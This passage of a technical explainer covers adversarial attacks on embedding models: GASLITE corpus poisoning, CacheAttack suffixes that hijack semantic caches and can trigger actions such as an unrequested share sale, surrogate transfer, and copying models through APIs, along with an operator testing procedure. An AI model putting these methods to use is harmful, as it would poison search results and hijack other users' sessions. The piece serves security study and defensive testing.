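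In the first stage, the attacker makes 50 variants of the trigger, each with one random token changed, and averages their gradients. Replacing a token moves the text beyond the small region that a single gradient describes, and averaging adds information about the score farther out.

The four-token model shows the benefit of averaging gradients when the shortlist has room for only two candidates. At "d a", the ordinary gradient puts d and c on the shortlist for the second position. Both would lower the score, so the search stalls at 0.949. The average gradient over the six texts that differ from "d a" in one token is about (−0.002, 0.291), which ranks c first, b second and d last. This puts b on the shortlist, and the search reaches 0.990.

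In the second stage, the attacker picks 20 positions at random and works through them one at a time. At each position, they try the 128 tokens with the highest estimates along with the current token, compute the exact similarity of each resulting text, and keep the text with the highest. Similarity never falls because the current token is among the options. The next position starts from the updated text but uses the same averaged gradients, so one set of gradients is used for up to 20 replacements.

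### Text that survives the tokeniser

The search operates on lists of tokens, but the attacker can only insert text. The target system's tokeniser may split that text into different tokens from the ones the attacker optimised.

A search can produce a list of tokens that doesn't correspond to any text. MiniLM's tokeniser, for example, always takes the longest piece that fits, so it splits "embeddings" into "em", "bed", "ding" and "s". A search might instead arrive at "em", "b", "ed", "ding" and "s". These tokens spell the same word, so when the word is entered as text, the tokeniser splits it into the usual four tokens and the model computes a different vector from the one it computed during the search.

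GASLITE converts each candidate to text and back to tokens, and discards it if the tokens change. It also excludes unprintable tokens and the special markers that a model uses internally. Zhong and colleagues' attack often fills its triggers with such markers, which a carefully configured tokeniser would treat as ordinary characters. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested without this protection, so their figures may overstate how well the older attack works.

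They measured what each improvement contributes by attacking E5, a model with 109 million parameters, with a single passage built for queries about Harry Potter. The passage built with the full method ranked in the top ten for 84.6% of the queries used to build it. The figure fell to 74.4% without the re-tokenisation check, 71.2% without gradient averaging, and 80.7% with only one replacement per round.

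Small differences in similarity can change a passage's ranking. Without gradient averaging, the passage's similarity to the target fell only from 0.975 to 0.966, but the passage dropped out of the top ten for roughly one query in seven.

### The cost of an attack

GASLITE's published settings specify 100 rounds. With 50 gradients per round, that makes 5,000 gradient computations. The number of exact checks is at most

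$$100 \times 20 \times 128 = 256{,}000$$

apart from the current tokens, which add 2,000. Trying MiniLM's whole vocabulary at one position takes about 30,500 runs, so an exhaustive search with the same budget would get through eight positions. GASLITE visits each of the 100 positions about 20 times.

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran this on an Nvidia 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming computers. They set a limit of 4,000 seconds per passage. Each passage took about 55 minutes for E5, or 83% of the limit, and less for MiniLM. Ten passages for E5 would take a little over nine hours on one card, and a hundred would take almost four days. An attacker targeting a single query could often stop much earlier.

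| Method | Length of crafted text | Time per passage | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip as Zhong and colleagues used it | 50 tokens | About 4 hours | Nvidia L40 |
| HotFlip with a mean query vector (Li and colleagues) | 50 tokens | 15 minutes | Nvidia L40 |
| Altered token vectors (Li and Lupart) | Same as the imitated document | About 2 minutes, plus training the decoder | Nvidia L4 |
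| GASLITE on E5 | 100 tokens plus the message | About 55 minutes | Nvidia 3090 |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the cards, text lengths and stopping rules differ. Ben-Tov and Sharif also compared GASLITE directly with Zhong and colleagues' attack and two methods from chatbot jailbreaking research, giving each method 4,000 seconds on the same kind of card. GASLITE reached the highest similarity and varied least over five runs.

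An attacker who has the model's weights can build an adversarial passage in minutes or hours on a single graphics card, then reuse it against every system that runs an unmodified copy of the model. For someone assessing a system, this matters more than the differences between the methods.

### First place for a known query

GASLITE always took first place in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test with 50 known queries, which also shows how much the choice of method matters. The queries came from MSMARCO, a public dataset of real searches and web passages. The researchers followed each toxic statement with either GASLITE's trigger, a copy of the query, or a trigger from Zhong and colleagues' HotFlip attack, which also had access to the collection and the correct answers.

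The table gives the share of queries for which the crafted passage came first.

| Model | Similarity score | Query copied | HotFlip | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Cosine | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| E5 | Cosine | 27% | 33% | 100% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 29% | 10% | 100% |
| MPNet (cosine version) | Cosine | 6% | 94% | 100% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Contriever | Dot product | 59% | 37% | 100% |
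| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 14% | 51% | 100% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| MPNet (dot-product version) | Dot product | 12% | 98% | 100% |

On MiniLM, the toxic statements alone had an average similarity of 0.016 to the queries, about as expected for unrelated texts. Copying the query raised this to 0.618, HotFlip to 0.959 and GASLITE to 0.974. HotFlip, the older attack, was therefore enough to rank first on MiniLM every time. The HotFlip and GASLITE averages would also exceed the 0.9 threshold in the earlier cache example, though this experiment tested only rankings.

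GASLITE made the largest difference on E5, GTR-T5 and the two Contriever models. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute HotFlip's poor results mainly to the tokeniser, which split its triggers into very different tokens from the ones the search had chosen. Part of GASLITE's lead therefore comes from checking that its text still splits into the chosen tokens, and an attacker could add the same check to HotFlip. The tokeniser can't be the only cause, since HotFlip failed on E5 but not on MiniLM, and both build on the language model BERT.

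A partly successful attack is also less likely to work on E5, because even ordinary text scores high on it. The unrelated toxic statements averaged 0.685. For a query about the name of a film cowboy's horse, the best genuine answer scored 0.905, so HotFlip's average score of 0.841 on this model would not have beaten it. GASLITE's passage for that query scored 0.976.

Contriever-MS scores passages by dot product, so a longer vector can also raise a passage's score. For the same query, the best genuine answer scored 1.97 on this model and the crafted passage scored 4.29. The crafted passage even scored higher than the query did against itself, which was 2.36.

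Newer models don't necessarily resist these attacks better. On Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, GASLITE's passages ranked in the top ten for every query and first for 96%. Passages with the query copied into them ranked first for 98%, even though GASLITE's passages had a higher average similarity (0.941 against 0.907). An attacker who knows the exact query therefore doesn't need gradients against this model.

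## Attacks without access to the model's weights

The gradient search runs on the attacker's own copy of the model. An attacker without a copy can still edit text in ways that disturb most embedding models, or use the system's replies to guide the edits. The attacker can also run the gradient search on a different model, either a public one or one trained to imitate the target, and the resulting text may also work on the target.

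### Edits that need no model

A typing error may be enough for evasion. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) misspelled one word in each search query and measured how much worse the top ten results became. On MSMARCO, Contriever lost about 42% of its score and BGE-M3, a multilingual model, lost about 17%. Three recent models built on large language models lost 6% to 12%. In Qwen's family of embedding models, the 8-billion-parameter version lost less than the 0.6-billion-parameter version on Natural Questions (10.1% compared with 17.4%).

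Newer models have less of an advantage with synonyms. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered every model's performance by 22% to 27% on MSMARCO. Automatic replacement can garble a question (one example turns "come out" into "arriving out"), which explains some of the drop. Short queries seem to be the most sensitive. Rewording the whole query lowered performance by 13% to 20% on MSMARCO, where queries average six words, but by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where they average 17.6.

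Li and colleagues chose these edits at random, whereas an attacker can try several and keep the one that works. However, worse search results are only indirect evidence of evasion, because they don't measure how often an edited message would fall below the threshold of a screen for known attacks.

The simplest edit for creating a collision is to put the expected query into the text. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, this often got a toxic statement into the top ten results, but on MiniLM the statement ranked first for only 10% of queries. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) recount in *EMPRA* that spammers used a similar trick in the early days of web search, stuffing pages with search terms, and that spam filters could detect it.

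Wei and colleagues tested a cruder version, in which the attacker overwrites part of an existing document with words from the query. This moved 37.8% of the documents ranked between 101 and 200 into the top ten, and 15.1% of those ranked below 1,000. Replacing a document's most important words with synonyms moved only 16.0% and 4.2%, respectively. On this collection, overwriting with query words also beat two more elaborate attacks, PRADA and PAT, at every starting rank. Wei and colleagues had adapted both from versions that were designed for re-rankers, models that read the query and a document together.

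Bigdeli and colleagues also attack re-rankers, but with readable text. Their method shifts the vectors of a document's sentences towards the query and the top-ranked document, converts the result back into sentences and inserts them into the document. It moved almost 96% of documents ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten. Embedding models process a document without seeing the query, so this figure may not apply to them.

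### Search guided by the system's replies

If a system displays similarity scores, an attacker can see whether each edit helped. To evade a match, the attacker can delete one word at a time to find the words that contribute most to the score, then replace those with synonyms. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks of this kind on text classifiers, as well as attacks that see only the classifier's final label. For an embedding model, the equivalent of that label is whether a query hits or misses a semantic cache.

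Finding a collision takes more searching. In a genetic search, the attacker keeps a pool of candidate texts, combines and randomly alters the highest-scoring ones, and repeats. Without gradients to guide the search, most alterations don't raise the score. On a model with MiniLM's vocabulary, a 20-token suffix allows about 610,000 single-token replacements, so 1,000 trials cover less than 0.2% of them.

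Zhang and colleagues used a genetic search as the baseline for their cache attack. It produced a match for 36.2% of questions on GPTCache, compared with 86.9% for their gradient search on a surrogate model. They don't specify whether the scores that guided the genetic search came from the target or the surrogate, so the comparison doesn't quite show what an attacker could achieve with the target's scores. A longer search might also match more questions, but it would require more requests, which the operator could notice.

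### CacheAttack

In CacheAttack, a method developed by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker has only a customer's access to the system and uses a public model's weights in place of the target's. The attacker chooses a question that a victim is likely to ask, writes a malicious prompt and appends a suffix that should make the cache match the prompt to that question.

With $g$ for the surrogate model, $p$ for the malicious prompt and $v$ for the victim's question, the attacker looks for the suffix $s$ that minimises

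$$1 - \cos\big(g(p \oplus s),\, g(v)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{PPL}(p \oplus s)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other. PPL is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. Low perplexity helps the prompt get past filters that look for gibberish. The search method is based on GCG, which is related to HotFlip and known from work on jailbreaking chatbots. GCG tests a random selection of the shortlisted tokens. The suffix opens with an instruction to disregard it, so that its odd words don't interfere with the language model's response to the malicious prompt.

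Some caches match prompts by region instead of by similarity score. A text falls on one side of a boundary or the other, so the search has no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a smooth curve during the search, so a suffix scores higher as it gets closer to the right side.

A suffix that works on the surrogate may fail on the target, so the attacker tests it there. They send the malicious prompt, then the victim's question, and judge from the reply time whether the cache matched the two. To calibrate this test, they send identical requests, which the cache will match, and requests with random additions, which it won't. They fit a bell curve to the logarithm of the reply times in each group and assign each new reply to the likelier group. If matches typically take 0.1 seconds and misses 2.5 seconds, with an equal spread, the dividing line is at

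$$\sqrt{0.1 \times 2.5} = 0.5 \text{ seconds}$$

After a failed test, the cache has presumably stored the genuine answer to the victim's question and would keep returning it, so the attacker waits for old entries to expire before trying again. CacheAttack-1 tests each suffix on the target, which is slow and easy to notice. CacheAttack-2 first discards suffixes that fail on the surrogate, then tests the others on the target. If one fails there, the search resumes.

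Popular questions may be harder to hijack than rare ones, though the experiments didn't explore this. If another customer has recently asked the victim's exact question, the cache already holds an entry with a similarity of 1, and a cache that returns the closest match would return that entry instead of the attacker's.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues paired 50 questions from Natural Questions with malicious prompts from a set of 4,185 written by a language model. The target cache used e5-small-v2 with a threshold of 0.8, and the surrogate was bge-small-en-v1.5. The researchers also attacked caches on two commercial services and a key-value cache, which stores a language model's intermediate calculations instead of finished answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the cache returned the planted entry.

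| Method | GPTCache | Key-value cache | AWS Bedrock | Azure API Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Genetic search | 36.2 | 34.0 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| CacheAttack-1 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 88.3 |
| CacheAttack-2 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 86.7 |

The commercial results show that the attack works outside a research set-up. They provide less evidence about transfer, because Zhang and colleagues don't separately describe the embedding models and thresholds those two caches use.

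A match doesn't always cause harm, because the language model sometimes refuses the malicious prompt and the cache stores the refusal. On GPTCache, the victim received a harmful reply for 81.1% of questions with CacheAttack-1 and 77.1% with CacheAttack-2. Swapping the language model for four others hardly changed the hit rate, which stayed between 81.0% and 84.6%. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 gradually lowered the hit rate.

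The damage is greater when the cached reply includes an action. In a demonstration with a trading assistant, the attacker planted a reply that included an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another customer asked about market news, the cache matched the question to the planted entry, and the assistant placed the order on that customer's account.

### Transfer between small models

The main test used a favourable pair of models. Zhang and colleagues also crafted suffixes on each of four small models and tested them on caches that used each of the other three. Rows show the surrogate model, columns show the target model, and values are hit rates in percent.

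| Surrogate | MiniLM | gte-small | e5-small-v2 | bge-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4 | 78.6 | 54.2 | 49.8 |
| gte-small | 80.1 | 92.1 | 58.3 | 52.6 |
| e5-small-v2 | 55.9 | 60.4 | 94.0 | 81.7 |
| bge-small | 50.7 | 56.1 | 86.9 | 93.1 |

An attacker who guesses the model correctly succeeds more than 92% of the time. If the guess is wrong, the hit rate averages 82% within two pairs of models (MiniLM with gte-small, and e5-small-v2 with bge-small) and 55% between the pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to similarities in architecture and training. The main test's 83% to 87% came from using a bge-small surrogate against e5-small-v2, the most successful of the twelve cross-model combinations, so 55% is a more cautious estimate for an attacker who knows nothing about the target.

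Suffixes crafted on other models succeeded at similar rates on MiniLM (62%) and e5-small-v2 (66%). This is surprising because unrelated texts in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests scored close to zero on MiniLM but high on a larger E5 model, which should make a threshold of 0.8 much easier to reach on E5. Repeated attempts after failed checks could have evened out the success rates.

An attacker who can't identify the target could also optimise a text on several surrogates at once. Liu and colleagues do this against text classifiers, varying each surrogate's weight. They also prefer texts whose close variants fool the surrogates too, because a text that depends on one exact wording often fails on another model. The transfer table suggests that combining MiniLM and bge-small would cover both pairs, but the experiments didn't include this combination.

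### Almost no transfer in large collections

Li and colleagues obtained a very different result for corpus poisoning. For each of eight retrieval models, they used HotFlip to build 50 passages of 50 tokens each from a set of training queries. They inserted the passages into collections of millions of documents and searched these with each of the other seven models, using queries not used in the attack. They counted an attack as successful if any of the 50 passages reached the top 20 results.

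That makes 56 combinations of source and target on each of three datasets. The average success rate over five runs was below 1% in every case. Even Contriever, which is very easy to attack with its own gradients, was almost immune to passages made using other models.

The attacker had little to transfer from some of the source models. Passages built on a GTE model larger than gte-small never reached the top 20 even on that model. Passages built on Contriever work well on Contriever, but partly because their vectors are long, which doesn't help on a model that uses cosine similarity. These cases don't explain why all 56 combinations failed.

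### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Cache attack | Corpus poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's query | Known in advance | Unseen |
| Condition for success | Similarity of at least 0.8 | Top 20 among millions of documents |
| Models | Four small English models | Eight models, most built on large language models |
| Search method | GCG with a perplexity term | HotFlip |
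| Check on the target | Yes | No |

Each study compared different pairs of models under otherwise equal conditions, so only the effect of using related models can be isolated. In the cache tests, moving from a related to an unrelated model lowered the success rate by 27 percentage points, but more than half of the attacks still worked. The greater variety of models in the poisoning study could increase the loss there, but passages also failed to transfer between Qwen3 and ReasonEmbed, which share a base model. Passages made for ReasonEmbed did succeed on ReasonEmbed itself, for up to 24.1% of queries. Li and colleagues also saw weak transfer among BERT-style models with similar training when they reran HotFlip in 2025. Similarity between models is evidently not enough for attacks to transfer in a large collection.

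The different conditions for success probably account for much of the gap. A crafted text that scores 0.95 on the surrogate and 0.82 on the target would still exceed a cache's threshold of 0.8. In a ranking, it would rank below a genuine answer that scores 0.905, as the best one did on E5 for the question about the film cowboy's horse. Attacks are harder still when the attacker hasn't seen the queries. Even with the exact weights, Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker reached the top ten for only a small share of arbitrary queries on most models.

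The search methods may also contribute. HotFlip's passages often mix fragments of several languages and scripts, which another model's tokeniser may split differently. The four small models in the cache study all use BERT's vocabulary, so they split a suffix into the same tokens. The perplexity term also pushes the suffix towards ordinary language, which embedding models are more likely to treat alike.

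Li and colleagues' attacker had only one attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues say they used CacheAttack-2, which checks suffixes on the target, for the later experiments. Their transfer table may therefore include suffixes that succeeded only after others had failed. If each suffix had a 10% chance of transferring and the attempts were independent, at least one of seven attempts would succeed 52% of the time.

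Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold and tried a genetic search, but only on caches. Neither study tried the other's condition for success or search method, or compared results with and without the check, so we can't separate the effects of these three factors from the data. An informative test would insert CacheAttack's texts into a large collection, search it with unseen queries, and report the success rate of the first attempt.

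The difference in set-up matters more to operators than the disagreement. An operator of a shared cache for predictable questions can expect text crafted on another small model to work fairly often, while an operator of a large search collection is at less risk from such text, at least if the attacker gets no feedback. Garra and colleagues' method for identifying hidden models relied on attacks transferring poorly between models, but it confused nomic-v1 with nomic-v1.5, which suggests that successive versions of a model may still be similar enough for attacks to transfer.

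### Hiding a document from an unknown model

Evasion may transfer between models more easily than collision. To hide a document from the results, an attacker only has to move its embedding far enough from the relevant queries, not to a particular point in the vector space. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can append a few tokens to a document, as a Wikipedia editor or a forum user might, but doesn't know the retrieval model, the queries or the rest of the collection.

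The attacker has a language model write sample queries that the document would answer. A gradient search on a surrogate model then picks tokens that lower the document's similarity to the closest of these queries. The attacker then edits the queries to bring them closer to the document again, and alternates between the two steps. The edited queries stand in for wordings that the attacker did not anticipate. The paper reports that the same tokens hide a document from various retrieval models built on large language models.

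Their explanation is that good retrieval models group texts by topic in similar ways. To support this, they had a language model write ten short texts on each of 24 topics and compared the texts' vectors. On one embedding model, texts about chemical engineering had similarities of 0.67 to 0.90 with each other and at most 0.58 with texts on other topics. They argue that if the added tokens push a document out of its topic on the surrogate, the same tokens will probably do so on the target.

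The two models' agreement on the 240 ordinary texts doesn't guarantee that they make similar mistakes, which the attack requires. The attacked document is still about its original topic, with odd tokens added at the end. A target model that judged topics perfectly would ignore those tokens, and the attack would fail.

### A surrogate trained on search results

An attacker who can query the target system can train a surrogate model on its results instead of guessing which public model it uses. In SentAttack, Wei and colleagues do this with the ten documents that the system returns for each query. Ten documents reveal little about the rest of the ranking, so the attacker also submits each of them as a new query. Each training query therefore takes eleven requests and yields up to 100 further documents.

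The training resembles that of an ordinary embedding model. The surrogate learns to score a query higher with documents from the query's top ten results than with documents from the second round or from the results of unrelated queries. The second-round documents are harder to distinguish from the top ten because they are close to the topic but not among the best answers.

To promote a document for a particular query, the attacker collects several hundred related documents in the same way and uses a clustering algorithm to pick five typical ones. The attacker appends each of these to a separate copy of the document, making five candidates. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to replace individual words with synonyms, aiming to make each candidate more similar to both the query and the appended document.

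Wei and colleagues tested this on 300 queries, with documents that started at various ranks outside the top 100. They also ran the same attack using the target's own gradients.

| Source of the gradients | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained without the second round | 32.1% | 72.5% |
| Surrogate trained with the second round | 35.2% | 74.3% |
| Target model | 38.8% | 77.1% |

Access to the weights improved the attack's results by only about three percentage points over a surrogate. The gap may be small because the attack doesn't use the weights to full effect. It allows only synonyms, to keep the text readable, and most documents stayed out of the top ten even with the target's gradients. GASLITE, which can use any tokens, took first place for every known query on nine other models. A surrogate might fall further behind in an attack that relies on the target's exact gradients.

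The surrogate and the target also both build on BERT, so it is still unclear how well the method imitates a different kind of model. Reaching the top 100 doesn't guarantee that anyone sees the document. When a re-ranker sorted those 100 results again, the promoted documents ranked 75.4 on average.

### Copying a model from its vectors

A service that returns complete vectors gives an attacker much more to learn from. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), Tamber, Xian and Lin copied two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They bought vectors for about 9.2 million queries and passages from MSMARCO, using 8.7 million to train a BERT model to produce the same vectors and the rest to monitor progress. Training maximised the cosine similarity between each original vector and the copy's vector for the same text.

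The table gives the cost of the larger of their two copies and its search quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the vectors | $88 | $68 |
| Cost of 268 hours of training | $198 | $198 |
| MSMARCO searches, original | 71.7 | 71.1 |
| MSMARCO searches, copy | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| Other collections, original | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| Other collections, copy | 46.7 | 47.1 |

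The copies match the originals closely on the kind of text they were trained on and less well elsewhere. A more direct test of fidelity uses the original to embed the documents and the copy to embed the queries, which works only if the copy places texts where the original would. For Cohere's model, this combination scored 51.9 on the other collections, almost as high as the original alone.

A rough copy costs far less. Training a smaller BERT model on 100,000 texts took six hours and about a dollar's worth of vectors. The resulting copy of Cohere's model scored 67.5 on MSMARCO searches, and the copy of OpenAI's model scored 59.4. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model is easier to copy because it also builds on BERT, which they infer from its published tokeniser. They advise companies to start from a less predictable base model and to reveal fewer details about it.

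These tests measured search quality, not attacks. Tamber and colleagues mention that an attacker could craft passages on the copy to raise their rank on the original, but they didn't try it. Wei and colleagues prove a bound that applies to such a copy. If all vectors have length 1 and the copy $g$ places every text within a distance $\delta$ of the original $f$, then the scores differ by at most

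$$\big|f(q)\cdot f(d) - g(q)\cdot g(d)\big| \le 2\delta$$

The guarantee is weak in practice. Even if the cosine between original and copied vectors is 0.995, the distance is 0.1, so a text that scores 0.95 on the copy might score only 0.75 on the original. Training also does not ensure that $\delta$ is small for adversarial text. The copy was trained on ordinary queries and passages, but a gradient search moves towards strings unlike any of them, where the two models' outputs are most likely to differ.

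## Testing how vulnerable a particular model is

Operators can run the strongest published attacks on their own embedding model, because they have its weights, the system's settings and often a log of real queries. An attacker may have only a copy of the model, which may be inaccurate exactly where the attack needs it to be accurate. If the operator uses an open model unchanged, the test result also shows what anyone who learns the model's name could do. The result depends heavily on the set-up, though. Two studies inserted ten crafted texts into the same collection and attacked models from the same family, but one measured a success rate of 43% and the other 0%.

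### The test procedure

The tester starts with the system's decision rule, such as a cache's threshold or the number of passages that a chatbot reads. A looser rule can hide the differences between models. When Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten passages about a topic, at least one reached the top 100 for nearly every query on all nine models. At least one reached the top ten for 27% to 100% of queries, depending on the model.

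Next, the tester decides what access the attacker has and how many texts they can insert. Ten is realistic for a support form that anyone can use, while a public wiki might take hundreds. The test should use the installation's length limit and any instruction the software adds to queries, because both change the vectors.

The test needs a strong attack, because an attack with a poor search can fail even on a vulnerable model. With one passage per topic, Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of the older HotFlip attack reached the top ten on Contriever for 2.4% of unseen queries, while GASLITE did so for 99.9%. Li and colleagues reran HotFlip in 2025 with searches of up to 20,000 steps and found that success generally kept rising with more steps, especially for a single passage. At 0.06 seconds per step, the longest search takes about 20 minutes, so a tester can reasonably continue until the success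 rate levels off.

If the attacker doesn't know the exact wording of the queries, the tester should craft the texts with one set of queries and measure success on another. A random split can still put nearly identical queries in both sets, because people often type nearly the same thing. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore measured success again on the 30% of test queries that least resembled any query used for crafting. Success fell from 64% to 57% for queries about iPhones and from 72% to 59% for queries about mortgages, so near-repeats had raised the original figures, but most of the effect remained.

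The usual measure is the attack success rate at k, which Ben-Tov and Sharif call appeared@k. For a set $A$ of crafted passages and a set $Q$ of test queries, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{\left|\{q \in Q : A \cap \mathrm{Top}_k(q) \neq \emptyset\}\right|}{|Q|}$$

Suppose the highest-ranked crafted passage comes 1st, 7th, 15th, 40th and 300th for five test queries. Then ASR@1 is 20%, ASR@10 is 40% and ASR@20 is 60%. A query with three crafted passages in its top ten counts only once, so the rate doesn't measure how many of the top results are the attacker's. For a cache, the tester counts the queries that match a crafted entry. To test whether attacks can evade a screen, they count the altered attacks it misses.

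The tester should also insert the attacker's message without the crafted trigger, to check whether it ranks well on its own. In the test with the invented phone brand, ten advertisements without triggers never reached the top ten, so the 76% success rate came entirely from the triggers.

Success has to be measured on text, so the crafted passages should go through the system's normal import. The set-up can greatly affect the results, as two HotFlip tests of Contriever-MS on MSMARCO show. In their 2026 comparison of retrieval models, Li and colleagues inserted 50 HotFlip documents, and at least one reached the top 20 for 89.3% of unseen queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted 100 passages, which reached the top ten for 2.3% of queries and the top 100 for 10.5%.

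Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted their passages as text, whereas the original HotFlip evaluation by Zhong and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the tokens directly. Li and colleagues' method builds on that work, so the tokeniser may explain much of the gap. It may not explain all of it, because Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages also had to contain a toxic statement. Despite the low figure, the model isn't safe, since GASLITE's passages, also inserted as text, reached the top ten for 53.9% of queries.

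Finally, the tester repeats the attack with different random seeds, because the search makes random choices. The attack on Contriever varied by 19.9 percentage points with a single passage in Li and colleagues' rerun, but by only 0.2 points with 50 passages. GASLITE is steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over five single-passage runs on E5. Because attackers can run the search several times and insert the passage that does best on their own queries, the tester should report that passage's result as well as the average.

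### Ten passages per topic

Ben-Tov and Sharif followed most of this procedure in their topic attacks. Their eight topics were Potter, iPhone, vaccine, sandwich, flower, mortgage, Boston and golf, which they chose from the nouns in MSMARCO's search queries after leaving out very rare and very common ones. Each topic had between 116 and 494 queries, half for crafting the passages and half for testing them. The message in every passage was a negative statement about the topic.

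The table gives the percentage of unseen queries for which a crafted passage reached the top ten, averaged over the eight topics. The last column is the standard deviation across topics.

| Model | Similarity score | One passage | Ten passages | Spread (ten passages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 0.3 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 11.0 |
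| E5 | Cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.3 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 14.4 |
| MPNet (dot-product version) | Dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 8.1 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 13.3 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 15.3 |
| MPNet (cosine version) | Cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 13.2 |

Even on the most resistant model, ten passages among 8.8 million were enough for about a quarter of the queries.

Small differences in the table mean little. The Potter topic has 123 queries, which leaves about 62 for testing, so one query changes its rate by 1.6 points. At a true rate of 50%, chance could move the result by about 12 points either way. Averaging over eight topics reduces this error, but the topics also differ widely. The gap between Contriever and MiniLM is real, but the order of ANCE and the dot-product version of MPNet could easily change with other topics.

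### Fifty documents and any subject

Li and colleagues (2026) also tested each of the eight models against the HotFlip documents made with its own weights. Six of the models have 4 to 8 billion parameters. The documents contained no message, and the held-back queries could be about anything.

The table covers four of the models. Each cell gives the percentage of queries for which a crafted document reached the top 20, first with ten documents and then with fifty, averaged over five seeds.

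| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | MSMARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 110 million | 78.8 / 94.8 | 49.0 / 89.3 | 94.4 / 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 6.3 / 21.2 | 0.6 / 6.1 | 22.7 / 55.0 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 11.0 |
| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Only the first two are small models. BGE-M3's rate ranges from 0.6% to 55.0% depending on the dataset and the number of documents, so readers can learn little about a model from a single figure.

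The zeros for GTE come from one model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, and one attack. But a smaller GTE model, GTE-ModernBERT, was vulnerable to Ben-Tov and Sharif's ten passages, which reached the top ten for 53% of topic queries. Li and colleagues couldn't determine what protects the larger model, because its developers haven't published the details of its training. One possible explanation was its attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before and after it. Converting Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to this kind of attention didn't make it consistently more robust, though the conversion may have needed much more training.

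### Dot products and long vectors

Models differ in vulnerability partly because of how they compute the similarity score. With a dot product, an attacker can make up for a poor angle with a long vector. In one experiment on Contriever, Li and colleagues measured an average vector length of 8.51 for crafted passages and 1.69 for ordinary ones. At five times the normal length, a crafted passage with a cosine of 0.2 scores as high as an ordinary passage that points in the same direction as the query.

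This doesn't work on every dot-product model. On Dragon+, a more resistant retrieval model, the crafted passages scored an average of 70.87, only 8% higher than the 65.65 for ordinary passages. Dot-product scoring favors long vectors, but the attacker still has to find text that produces them.

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic test, attacks using ten passages had an average success rate of 79% against the four dot-product models and 52% against the five cosine models. Without the two Contriever models, the dot-product average drops to 58%. The two versions of MPNet make a closer comparison because they share a base model, and attacks succeeded about twice as often against the dot-product version (55.6% compared with 26.5%). The two versions also differ in fine-tuning and pooling, so the similarity measure may not be the only cause of the gap. ANCE also uses a dot product, but its last layer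 normalises the output, which probably keeps its vectors at nearly the same length.

A tester can check whether an attack exploits vector length by comparing the vector lengths of crafted and ordinary passages. Such attacks don't work on models that scale every vector to length 1, as MiniLM does.

### Concentrated embedding spaces

Some models place all texts in a narrow part of the embedding space, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine between random pairs of texts. If vectors with 384 entries were spread evenly in all directions, the average would be 0, and the cosine of any one pair would typically be within about 0.05 of that.

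An idealised model shows how concentration could help an attacker. Suppose every ordinary text's vector combines a direction that all texts share with a part specific to its content, and unrelated texts have an average cosine of $m$. If the specific parts of a query and a passage have a cosine of $t$, the whole vectors have a cosine of

$$\cos(q, p) = m + (1 - m)\,t$$

A text with no particular subject, whose vector points only along the shared direction, scores $\sqrt{m}$ against every query. With $m = 0.8$, it scores 0.894, while a genuine passage with $t = 0.4$ scores 0.88. With $m = 0.1$, it scores 0.316 and the genuine passage scores 0.46. Both spaces rank ordinary passages identically, because their order depends only on $t$, but the text with no particular subject outranks the genuine passage only in the concentrated space, where $m = 0.8$. Real spaces are less regular, and the attacker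 must still find a text whose vector lies close to the shared direction.

The evidence from real models mostly agrees. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that among the cosine models, the more concentrated ones tended to be easier to attack. A rough measure of concentration is the average cosine of the unrelated toxic statements from their known-query test. It was 0.001 on MPNet and 0.016 on MiniLM, the two most resistant models, compared with 0.397 on GTR-T5 and 0.685 on E5. Arctic is an exception, with an average of only 0.166 but the highest attack success rate of the five.

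Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between average cosine and attack success on MSMARCO. They left out Contriever-MS because its long vectors would distort the comparison, leaving seven models. Even with fifty documents, only three of these had a success rate above 1%, and the highest was 10.1%. The correlation therefore depends on a few models that also differ in many other ways.

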